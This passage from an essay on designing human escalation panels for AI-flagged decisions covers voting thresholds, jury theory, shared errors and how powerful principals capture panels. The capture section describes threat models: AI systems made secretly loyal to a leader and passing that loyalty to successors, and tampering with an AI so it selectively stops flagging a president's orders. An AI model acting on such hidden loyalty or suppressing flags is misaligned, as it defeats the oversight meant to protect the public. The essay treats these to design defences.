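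Here the prior odds are 1 to 19. A vote to uphold is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, times as likely when the decision is dangerous as when it is harmless, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 2.67. A vote to release multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which is the same as dividing them by 3.5. Release votes therefore count for more, and this is why a 5–4 vote to uphold slightly lowers the odds. If k of the nine members vote to uphold,

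odds of danger = (1/19) × (0.8/0.3)^k × (0.2/0.7)^(9 − k)

Let C be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a mistaken override. Blocking has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger times C exceed one, so the best threshold is the smallest k for which this holds. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, use the same quantities for a criminal trial and combine the prior odds and the costs of the two errors into one number, the relative cost of acquittal.

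If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is seven votes. It falls to six if a miss is ten times as bad as a mistaken override, five if it is a hundred times as bad, four at a thousand and three at ten thousand. The threshold drops by one vote for roughly every ninefold increase in this ratio, because switching one vote from release to uphold multiplies the odds by 2.67 × 3.5. A designer therefore doesn't need precise estimates, since being wrong about C or the prior odds by a factor of three moves the best threshold by at most one vote.

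Blocking a decision should take fewer votes when a miss would be catastrophic, because preventing even a small fraction of a miss on average can be worth many mistaken overrides. Out of 1,000 flags, lowering the threshold from five votes to four prevents 0.83 misses on average and adds 163 mistaken overrides. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 197 times as bad as a mistaken override. Similarly, according to *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, a whole group of animals may flee when only a small proportion of its members react to a possible predator, since fleeing needlessly is far less harmful than being eaten.

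The same paper credits the economists Nitzan and Paroush with showing that the best threshold also depends on the group's size and on how reliable its information is. Suppose nine reviewers each notice only 40% of dangers but uphold only 5% of false flags. A majority of them would block 27% of dangerous decisions, fewer than one reviewer would alone. If two votes were enough to block a decision, they would block 93% of dangerous decisions and 7% of harmless ones. Reviewers may miss this many dangers when the danger is hard to spot, as the broken counting rules were in the emissions experiment. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* also argues that majority rule is less reliable than people assume (its "quorum" is a threshold in the sense used here).

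Lowering the threshold whenever someone mentions a catastrophe creates two problems. First, a mistaken override can be catastrophic too, as in the virus case, where blocking publication could delay a vaccine. If both errors could kill a similar number of people, C is close to one and the best threshold is seven again. Second, if the threshold depended on the harm alleged in the flag, an AI could reduce the number of votes it needed by describing the worst imaginable outcome. It would be safer to set thresholds in advance for broad classes of decision, such as releasing an engineered organism, and to have someone other than the AI assign each case to a class.

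The formula also suggests different thresholds for temporary and permanent blocks. If another month's delay is a ninth as bad as a permanent block and still prevents the harm while it lasts, the delay should require about one fewer vote.

### Who must win the votes?

With nine members voting, requiring four votes to block a decision is the same as requiring six to release it. The second description makes it clearer that the principal has to persuade two-thirds of the panel.

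Some American state courts use the opposite arrangement. Nebraska's constitution requires five of the supreme court's seven judges to agree before the court can strike down a statute, and North Dakota's requires four of five. In January 2015 four Nebraska judges found that a law on routing the Keystone XL oil pipeline violated the state constitution. The law survived because the other three held that the challengers lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and gave no opinion on the law itself. In November 2025 three of the five judges who heard a challenge to North Dakota's abortion ban in the state's supreme court found it unconstitutional, but the ban still took effect.

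Supermajority rules rest on an argument for deferring to legislatures. Legislators are elected, have already debated the statute, and have also sworn to uphold the constitution. The legal scholar James Bradley Thayer therefore argued in 1893 that a court should overturn a statute only when the legislature has made a very clear mistake. Requiring a supermajority is one way to enforce this, because it is hard to call a mistake clear when nearly half the judges don't see it. Mistaken deference is also easier to reverse, because a legislature can repeal a bad law that was upheld, while restoring a good law that the court wrongly struck down may require a constitutional amendment.

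Most of this argument fails for a flagged catastrophe. The strongest objection is that reversibility is a reason for making it easier to block, since the minister can apply again next year if the panel wrongly blocks the bacterium, but nobody can recall the bacterium from wild grassland. An elected minister has some claim to deference through being accountable to voters, but a chief executive or a laboratory director has no such claim. The principal has already considered the risks, which is evidence of safety. But if the designer measured the one-in-twenty rate on decisions that principals had actually made, the rate already includes that evidence, and requiring seven votes out of respect for the principal's judgment would count it twice.

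The case for deferring to the minister is stronger when the panel would be overriding a value judgment. If the reviewers agree with her about how likely the bacterium is to spread and disagree only about how much grassland the harvest is worth, she has the better claim to decide. The panel could respect that claim by voting first on whether the risk exceeds a limit that the legislature has set.

A third arrangement requires unanimity for either outcome, which Povilonis (2026) calls "symmetrical unanimity". In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise the jury is hung. If an escalation panel used that rule, the default would apply whenever the reviewers were divided.

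### Voting as though one vote decides

All these figures depend on members voting for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that members who care only about reaching the right verdict may have reason to vote against their own judgment, and that requiring unanimity can then lead to more innocent people being convicted.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a mistaken override, every member of the panel of nine wants to block any decision with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that blocking takes all nine votes, and that one member has read the file and leans towards release. Her vote matters only if the other eight all vote to uphold the flag, because otherwise the decision goes ahead whatever she does. If her colleagues vote for what they believe, eight votes to uphold mean that all eight saw danger and she alone did not.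 The decision is then 97% likely to be dangerous, so she should vote to uphold despite her own reading.

If her colleagues reason the same way, their votes no longer reflect what they saw. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no member would do better by changing only her own strategy. In this example, a member who leans towards release votes to uphold 61% of the time. Each member then upholds 92% of dangerous decisions and 73% of harmless ones, and all nine agree to block 48% of the dangerous decisions and 5.7% of the harmless ones. Under a threshold of six, they would block 91% and 2.5%, so unanimity is worse on both counts.

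A threshold of six also gives members no reason to vote against their own reading of the case. A member's vote changes the outcome only when the others are split 5–3 in favor of blocking. In that situation, the chance of danger is 31% if she sees danger too, so she should block, and 4.5% if she doesn't, so she should release.

When members vote strategically, a panel that must be unanimous to block a decision blocks more harmless decisions as it grows. It blocks 3.0% of them with three members, 5.7% with nine and 6.6% with twenty-five. Duggan and Martinelli extend this result from evidence that points either to guilt or to innocence to evidence of any strength. They prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero under every rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

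The same reasoning applies in reverse if any single member can block, so that release requires a unanimous vote, a rule that may seem attractive for catastrophes. A member who sees danger would know that her vote matters only if her eight colleagues see none, so she might vote to release despite her concern. Even if a miss were a thousand times as bad as a mistaken override, the panel would do best to release after an honest 8–1 vote for release.

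Few people consciously reason like this. Feddersen described the model as abstract and not an account of how jurors actually think, according to Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*. People might still behave as the model predicts, and Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put volunteers in groups of three or six, gave each person private evidence about a defendant's guilt, and varied the voting rule and whether the group could deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

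Guarnaschelli and colleagues reconcile the two findings with a model in which voters respond to incentives but also make errors. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. Suppose members of the panel of nine follow the strategies above, but each accidentally casts the opposite vote 10% of the time. Unanimity then blocks 3.2% of harmless decisions instead of 5.7%, while a threshold of six blocks 4.7% instead of 2.5%. Unanimity therefore produces fewer wrongful blocks than a threshold of six, which matches the laboratory result. But it also becomes an even worse safeguard, because it stops only 20% of the dangerous decisions.

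In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), Coughlan replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries, mistrials and communication. With mistrials, acquittal also requires unanimity, so a juror's vote matters both when all the others want to convict, which suggests guilt, and when all the others want to acquit, which suggests innocence. Assuming that her vote is decisive therefore gives her much less reason to abandon her own view. With communication, jurors who share what they know before voting have nothing left to infer from one another's votes. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

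An escalation panel could easily have the second feature, because a separate first ballot followed by discussion lets members share evidence. Duggan and Martinelli accept that one non-binding straw vote is enough when evidence comes in only two kinds, but point out that members cannot convey subtler opinions with a yes-or-no vote. They would convey more by giving probabilities and reasons, as in the wheat procedure. Sharing evidence this way also requires members to want roughly the same thing. If one thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a mistaken override and another thinks it is ten thousand times as bad, each has a reason to exaggerate on the first ballot.

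Coughlan's result also depends on a mistrial being tolerable. The state can usually retry a defendant after a hung jury, but a panel that cannot agree about an epidemic may not have time for a second hearing. Coughlan's result still makes strategic voting a weaker objection to unanimity than the original theorem suggests. The stronger objection is that even if all nine members vote honestly, a unanimity rule lets through 87% of dangerous decisions (see the first table).

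### When everyone agrees

The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, tried capital cases before 23 or 71 judges. According to the Talmud, if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free.

Complete agreement can be statistically suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider witnesses at a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that 52% of witnesses pick out a guilty suspect and 13% pick out an innocent one. If one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Many fallible, independent witnesses are unlikely to all agree, so the longer the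 agreement continues, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* applies a similar argument to corrupted courts. In the model, a bench is captured with some small probability and then convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise the judges vote independently. A single dissent therefore proves that the bench was not captured, and if capture is common enough, a conviction with one dissenter is stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one. The Sanhedrin's rule then deters capture, because a ruler who buys the whole bench to get a conviction would get an acquittal instead.

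Even a low rate of capture can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of danger than a split one. On the panel of nine, a decision is 97% likely to be dangerous after an 8–1 vote to uphold. If one panel in a hundred is captured and upholds everything unanimously, that probability is only 43% after a 9–0 vote. The two votes would be equally strong evidence if about one panel in 6,000 were captured. At one in a hundred, if blocking a safe decision is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the best rule would be the Sanhedrin's: block after seven or eight votes to uphold, and release after nine.

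A panel can be compromised without bribery. Every flagged case comes with a brief that recommends upholding the decision, so a panel that merely repeats the brief will uphold harmless and dangerous decisions alike. This fits Dewan's model better than ordinary herding does. When judges copy an early speaker who has looked at the evidence, their unanimity still carries some information about the truth, as Dewan acknowledges, and the reversal may not occur.

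Other assumptions are harder to accept:

- **Honest unanimity is rare.** In the model, 23 honest judges who are each right 80% of the time would convict a guilty defendant unanimously in about one case in 170. Real reviewers see the same evidence, and some dangers are obvious to everyone. Obvious cases make unanimity less suspicious, though only up to a point. If one panel in a hundred upholds everything, a 9–0 vote can never make danger more than about 84% likely from a starting point of one in twenty.
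- **Captured judges do not stage a dissent.** A captor who knows the rule will tell one judge to vote the other way. If captured panels did this half the time, the chance of danger after an 8–1 vote would fall from 97% to 75%. Dewan replies that the Sanhedrin made false dissent costly, since scribes recorded each judge's reasons and the court reconsidered overnight. The secret final ballot in the wheat procedure would remove that obstacle. Dewan also accepts that the rule would not help against a packed court such as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015, where the government needed only a majority and dissenters continued to dissent.
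- **Judges vote in order, the most junior first.** If the last judge wants a conviction and everyone before him has voted to convict, he can secure it by dissenting. Reviewers voting at the same time cannot do this, so the rule would release 13% of dangerous decisions just because all nine members had correctly recognised the danger.
- **Convicting the innocent is the worse error.** For catastrophes the reverse is usually true, and this matters most. In the example with one compromised panel in a hundred, releasing after a 9–0 vote stops being the best choice once a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a mistaken override. If it is more than 19 times as bad, blocking is right even if the vote is worthless, because the flag alone justifies it.

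Dewan's reading also reconstructs why the rule might make sense, but doesn't show how well it worked. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the requirement that a court wait overnight in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. The medieval jurist Maimonides explained that a capital court must include somebody who argues for the accused.

For an escalation panel, the model is most useful for judging unanimous votes to *release*. Dewan argues that unanimity is suspect when it favours the outcome captors want, and that the rule would reverse if captors wanted acquittals and wrongful acquittal were the worse error. Both conditions hold when a powerful principal wants a potentially catastrophic decision released. If one panel in a hundred unanimously releases whatever the principal wants, a decision that all nine members release still has a 1% chance of being dangerous, compared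 with about one in 160,000 after an 8–1 release. If releasing a dangerous decision is a hundred times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking after a unanimous release has the lower expected harm.

Automatically blocking unanimous releases would still be a poor rule, because many false flags may be obviously false. If every member could immediately recognize half of the false flags, the chance of danger after a unanimous release would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A separately chosen second panel could review unanimous releases in the most serious class of cases.

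### How shared errors change the figures

Between fully independent reviewers and a captured bench are reviewers who share some of their errors. Suppose each of the nine still upholds 80% of dangerous decisions and 30% of harmless ones, but half the time she copies a common source that has the same error rates, such as the prevailing view in her field. This is the opinion leader model from earlier, with a correlation of 0.25. No individual's record changes, but the panel's does:

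| Votes needed to uphold | Dangerous blocked: independent | Dangerous blocked: shared errors | Harmless blocked: independent | Harmless blocked: shared errors | Upheld flag is right: independent | Upheld flag is right: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 85% | 10% | 25% | 34% | 15% |
| 6 | 91% | 81% | 2.5% | 18% | 66% | 19% |
| 7 | 74% | 76% | 0.4% | 10% | 90% | 28% |
| 8 | 44% | 62% | 0.04% | 3.6% | 98% | 47% |
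| 9 | 13% | 31% | 0.002% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 72% |

Raising the threshold now does much less to prevent mistaken overrides. When the common source wrongly indicates that a harmless decision is dangerous, each member votes to uphold the flag with probability 65%, so the panel can easily reach seven votes. A designer who chose a seven-vote threshold expecting nine in ten blocks to be justified would find that fewer than three in ten were. High thresholds do catch more dangerous decisions than before, because members who share a source also tend to be right together.

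Shared errors can raise or lower the best threshold. Each vote is weaker evidence, so it takes more votes to outweigh the prior odds or a difference in how bad the two errors are. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold rises from seven to nine. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it falls from five to three, and the panel then blocks 95% of dangerous decisions and 40% of harmless ones. With independent reviewers and a threshold of five, the same panel would have blocked 98% and 10%, and no threshold can make up the difference.

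## How can a powerful decision-maker capture the panel?

A panel that follows every procedure and uses the best threshold can still release a dangerous decision if the principal controls its reviewers. The earlier figures on unanimous votes used an invented rate of one captured panel in a hundred. That rate would be far too low for a principal who badly wanted a decision released and controlled the reviewers' careers.

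According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the people most likely to seize power with AI are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects that build the most capable systems. A head of state could use AI systems that obey only him to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part in a coup. A chief executive could order her company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to her, and those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors. A small group might keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan strategy or break into military computers.

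These principals also have the best means of capturing a panel. A head of state may control appointments, budgets and the police, a military commander controls secret information, and the head of an AI company controls the system that flags decisions. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But leaders might consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity, so a panel that takes years to capture could be useful even if it would eventually be captured.

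### Ways to capture a panel

Suppose a president orders the AI systems that control the capital's security drones to obey his office alone. The AI system drafting the order flags it because it would let him defy the courts without any police officer's agreement. A panel of nine reviewers will decide whether the order takes effect.

The president can capture the panel most easily by choosing its members himself. Some respected lawyers sincerely believe that a president should have sole command of the security forces, and he could appoint them instead of cronies. A rule against conflicts of interest would not exclude them.

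Even if somebody else chooses the members, the president may still pay them. A member whose contract is up for renewal every year knows, without being told, that she might lose it if she votes to block a decision. The prospect of a later job can influence members in the same way, and it is harder to prevent because nobody has to mention it. People who understand military AI have few possible employers, and most of those may be the government and its suppliers.

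The decision-maker can also threaten or remove panel members. Dismissing one member warns the other eight, and a tax investigation into one member may be just as effective a warning.

A president who leaves the members alone can still control what reaches them. He might replace the clerk who compiles the case file, or classify the drones' software so that only staff cleared by his own government can read it. He might exempt "operational security matters" from the panel's review by decree. Or his staff might split the order into twelve software updates, none of them alarming enough for the AI to flag.

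If the president can alter the AI so that it stops flagging his decisions, he doesn't need to capture the panel, because it would never learn that the drone order existed. A careful president would suppress only the flags about the drones, since it might give him away if all flags suddenly stopped. If the AI normally flags two government decisions a month, three months without a flag would happen by chance only about one time in 400.

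Rules about the panel's membership don't help against this, so protection has to come from outside the panel. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties that cover the models, their training data and the code used to train them, along with security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A president would then have to corrupt more than one supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of outside verification, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that can withstand deception. Only verification close to the highest level would help much here, because anyone who alters the AI will also try to fool the auditors. According to the same paper, even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

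### How many loyal members are enough?

A member is loyal if she always votes to release the principal's decisions. When blocking a decision takes k of n votes, n − k + 1 loyal members can prevent it however the others vote. On a panel of nine, the principal needs five loyal members to guarantee release if blocking takes five votes, but only three if it takes seven.

Suppose 20% of a large pool of qualified people are loyal to the president, and a lottery draws nine of them. The probability of drawing exactly j loyal members is

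C(9, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(9 − j)

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from nine. Adding up the cases from five upwards gives a loyal majority 2% of the time. Adding them up from three upwards gives 26%, so a seven-vote threshold leaves the president able to prevent a block on about one panel in four.

| Votes needed to block | Loyal members who can prevent it | Chance of drawing that many | Dangerous decisions blocked |
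|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 | 9% | 58% |
| 7 | 3 | 26% | 31% |

The last column assumes that the other members judge independently and each recognise 80% of dangerous decisions, as in the earlier tables. Under a threshold of five, a panel with no loyal members would block 98% of dangerous decisions, and this one blocks 81%. Most of the drop comes from panels on which the loyal members are a minority. Two loyal members can't prevent a block by themselves, but with them on the panel, five of the other seven members must vote for it. A designer who fears capture therefore has a reason to lower the threshold, although doing so leads to more mistaken overrides.

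A president who names the panel's members can expect far more loyal members than a lottery would give him. Even if he misjudges one nominee in five, he gets a loyal majority 98% of the time and at least three loyal members on all but about one panel in 3,000. Naming only some of the members also helps him. With three loyal appointees and six members drawn by lot, he gets a loyal majority 34% of the time.

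The lottery also protects the panel only if someone keeps the president from filling the pool with loyalists. If 40% of the pool is loyal, a nine-member panel will have a loyal majority 27% of the time. Even with a pool that is only 20% loyal, the president could get aAfavorable panel through repeated draws. Suppose blocking an order takes seven votes, so three loyal members can prevent it. If the president can withdraw his order and resubmit it to a newly drawn panel, he has a 60% chance of getting a panel with at least three loyal members within three attempts. A resubmitted decision should therefore go back to the same people.

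### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on reviewers' independence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit, and each hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

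Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change how about half of 473 factories were audited over two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

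Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

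The new arrangement made such false readings about 80% less likely. It also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Their owners presumably expected the regulator to learn the truth and act on it, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where they didn't depend on the factory for their pay. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the change in incentives, not just from recruiting more honest auditors. This suggests that a panel should not rely on its members' good character alone.

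The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks would be a weak incentive if auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would not be enough if the fee didn't cover the work. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one cost, while auditors in the experiment received 45,000.

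A panel could copy the random assignment and the central fund quite easily. Rechecking is harder, because nobody can rerun the drone order to see whether the panel was right, the way an engineer can measure smoke again ten days later. The factories were also much weaker than the principals who matter most here, since a president may be able to dismiss the regulator and rewrite the audit law, which a textile mill cannot do. So the experiment is better evidence about panels that check companies than about panels that check governments.

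Some proposals for AI regulation would nearly recreate Gujarat's old system. Governments would license private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and these organisations would compete for the developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) objects to this conflict of interest and proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated a risk. But an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it has less incentive to judge accurately the risk of disasters that would bankrupt it.

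### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known panel that a technology company has created to check itself. It has 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations but need not follow them.

Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board in 2020 and then helped them choose the other members. Since then it has had little formal power over individual members. Under Meta's published rules, the company cannot fire a member, and its employees, their spouses and its former employees cannot join the board.

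Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which should protect the money already in it if the board makes an unwelcome ruling, but can't protect future funding. Meta committed $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the funding significantly, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might then stop paying. The board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

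A month later Meta committed more money, and the Oversight Board's announcement praised the company's leadership in supporting an independent body. Some of the money for 2028 had still not arrived, according to Quartz (2026), citing Engadget. The board also wanted to work with AI companies, which might have given it other sources of income, but Meta had not moved forward with that.

Meta also influences what the board considers. Users can appeal only after Meta has made its final decision, and the bylaws exclude some posts that are illegal in a relevant country, as Lawfare explains. The board also depends partly on Meta to refer broader questions to it. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for advice on how it moderated posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the board called the withdrawal "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight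 Board* (2022). Platformer's sources said referrals had slowed again in the months before April 2026.

The Oversight Board still criticizes Meta publicly, though a board that feared for its budget might have kept quiet so soon after the funding dispute. In October 2026, a few months after the dispute, its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of the Brazilian elections and of an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals.

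A decision-maker can also influence a panel in subtle ways. *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* argues that the board's wish to be influential led it to favour consensus and simplicity and to avoid the hardest questions it faced. The board's binding power also covers only single posts, where Meta loses little by obeying, so its record is weak evidence of whether Meta would obey a panel that blocked a product the company's future depended on.

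In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. She has also criticised the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out principles for its Claude models, because it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. Two of her colleagues on the board cite this criticism in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*. They add that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has an unpublished governing agreement and trustees who serve one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust in ways few people understand. They want AI companies to create independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. These would resemble escalation panels, but Meta's experience suggests they would also need funding several years in advance and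 the right to choose their own cases.

### Ethics boards inside AI companies

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identify five choices in designing such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether its decisions bind), and resources. A company that doesn't want the board to constrain it can use any of these choices to weaken it. For example, the company can give the board only abstract principles to interpret, or appoint part-time members who have no staff and rely on management for information.

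Two failures show how fragile these boards can be. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of opposition to some of the members. In 2022 the police-equipment company Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project amid the criticism, so the resignations had some effect. But members can resign only once, and the company can then appoint a new board.

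Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could report to the directors' risk committee and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give the board a source of information other than management. An analysis in Lawfare argues that independent committees have been ineffective when they operate only at board level, and proposes extending protection against removal to safety functions within AI companies. For an escalation panel, that would mean protecting the engineers who maintain the flagging system as well as the nine people who vote.

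### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a more encouraging precedent. A *data monitoring committee* is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review a trial's results while it is still running. The drug company usually appoints and pays them and can reject their advice, which gives it leverage it could use to capture them. Even so, in December 2006 such a committee told Pfizer that 82 patients had died while taking its experimental cholesterol drug torcetrapib with an older drug, compared with 51 who took only the older drug. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent around $800 million.

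Other features of these trials make up for the way companies choose the members. The committee can compare the treatment groups but the company's staff cannot, so the company has little chance to slant the account. Before any results arrive, members often agree on statistical rules for stopping the trial, which makes bad news harder to explain away. The company also needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug, so it would gain little by ignoring a warning about deaths that the regulator would later see.

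An outside authority can also make a committee's warning public. In March 2021 a committee convened by the US National Institutes of Health to oversee a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine told the company and federal health officials that the announced efficacy of 79% might rest on outdated data. The officials published the warning within hours, and AstraZeneca issued a figure of 76% later that week.

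An escalation panel could have its own investigators, criteria written in advance and a right to report to an outside authority. If the decision-maker is a chief executive, that authority could be a regulator or a court. A head of state may have nobody above them who can act on a warning, and trial committees offer little guidance for that case.

### Can a US president dismiss the members?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove its five members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

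On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officials who exercise part of it must answer to him. They also reasoned that he can be responsible to voters for those officials' actions only if he can remove them. The ruling overturned whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected members of many independent agencies.

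The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A federal panel that could block a laboratory or an AI company would almost certainly be exercising that power. It might still restrain a company's chief executive, but the president could dismiss its members at will, and a chief executive on good terms with him could ask him to do so. A panel of officials with the power to block the president's own orders would probably fare worse, since the ruling rests on the idea that nobody within the executive branch may control him.

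The ruling has limits. On the same day, the Court decided 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her case continued (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's exception rests on its "distinct historical tradition". A new panel would have no such tradition. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal, and didn't settle the position of lower-ranking officials. *A President Unbound*, a critical essay on the California Law Review's website, predicts that the president will have more unchecked power but finds the ruling's full implications unclear.

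Several kinds of panel remain possible. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the majority accepting that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Such an agency could investigate a flagged decision and report on it, but presumably could not block it. The president cannot remove federal judges with life tenure, so a court like the Surveillance Court could rule on flags if Congress can frame them as legal disputes. The ruling does not affect a private panel that an AI company creates by contract, because that panel is not part of the government.

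The Congressional Research Service also mentions quorums and supermajority votes as ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over an agency. Dismissing members is much less useful to a president if the panel needs votes to release a decision than if it needs votes to block one. Suppose six of nine members want to block a company's decision that the president favours. If blocking it takes five votes, he can dismiss two of the six and the decision goes ahead. If releasing it takes five votes, he can dismiss all six and still have only three votes. He must then find replacements, and the Senate must confirm them if the law requires its consent. However, empty seats can also stop a panel from working at all.

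### What protection costs

Dividing the appointments among several bodies forces the principal to win over more than one of them. Suppose the legislature, the senior judges and the national academy of sciences each name three of the nine members. A president who controls one of these bodies gets three loyal members, who cannot stop the other six from reaching a five-vote threshold but can stop them from reaching a seven-vote one. Dividing the appointments achieves little where one party controls all three bodies, and any of the bodies could weaken the panel by refusing to name its three members.

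Long single terms remove members' hope of reappointment and make it slower for a principal to appoint a majority of the panel. If nine members serve nine years each and one leaves every year, a president who fills the vacancies has a majority after five years. With eighteen-year terms and a vacancy every two years, a president limited to eight years in office names only four members. But incompetent members also stay for eighteen years, and someone who understood AI well when she joined may not understand it ten years later. Banning members from later jobs with the principal would make long terms more effective, but it would also discourage many of the best candidates unless the panel paid them enough to give up those jobs.

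When panel members are chosen by lot, the principal has no appointments to make and little time to influence the people drawn. This works best with a large and varied pool, which may not exist for a technical case. If only 60 people in a country understand how AI systems command drones, most of them may work for the defence ministry or its contractors. If 60% of a pool is loyal to the principal, the panel will have a loyal majority about 73% of the time. The designer can widen the pool by admitting people who know less, but that again trades competence for independence.

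Keeping the members' names secret makes it harder to bribe or threaten them, but it also stops journalists from discovering that a member owns shares in the company under review. A president with an intelligence service may learn the names anyway, and then they are secret only from the public. If a new panel is chosen for each case, publishing the names after the ruling would be a reasonable compromise, though members would still worry about retaliation.

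A secret ballot has fewer drawbacks, because a briber cannot check whether a member voted as agreed. But if the vote is unanimous, a published tally such as 9–0 reveals how everyone voted. The panel could publish the result at once and the tallies some years later, but the public would have to wait to see how far the AI's brief had swayed the members.

Foreign members do not depend on the principal for their careers, and he cannot easily prosecute them. They may also make different mistakes from the local experts. But few governments would show them classified drone software, and their own governments may want a rival's project blocked even if it is safe. International appointment doesn't guarantee independence from companies either. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties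 to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies it assesses.

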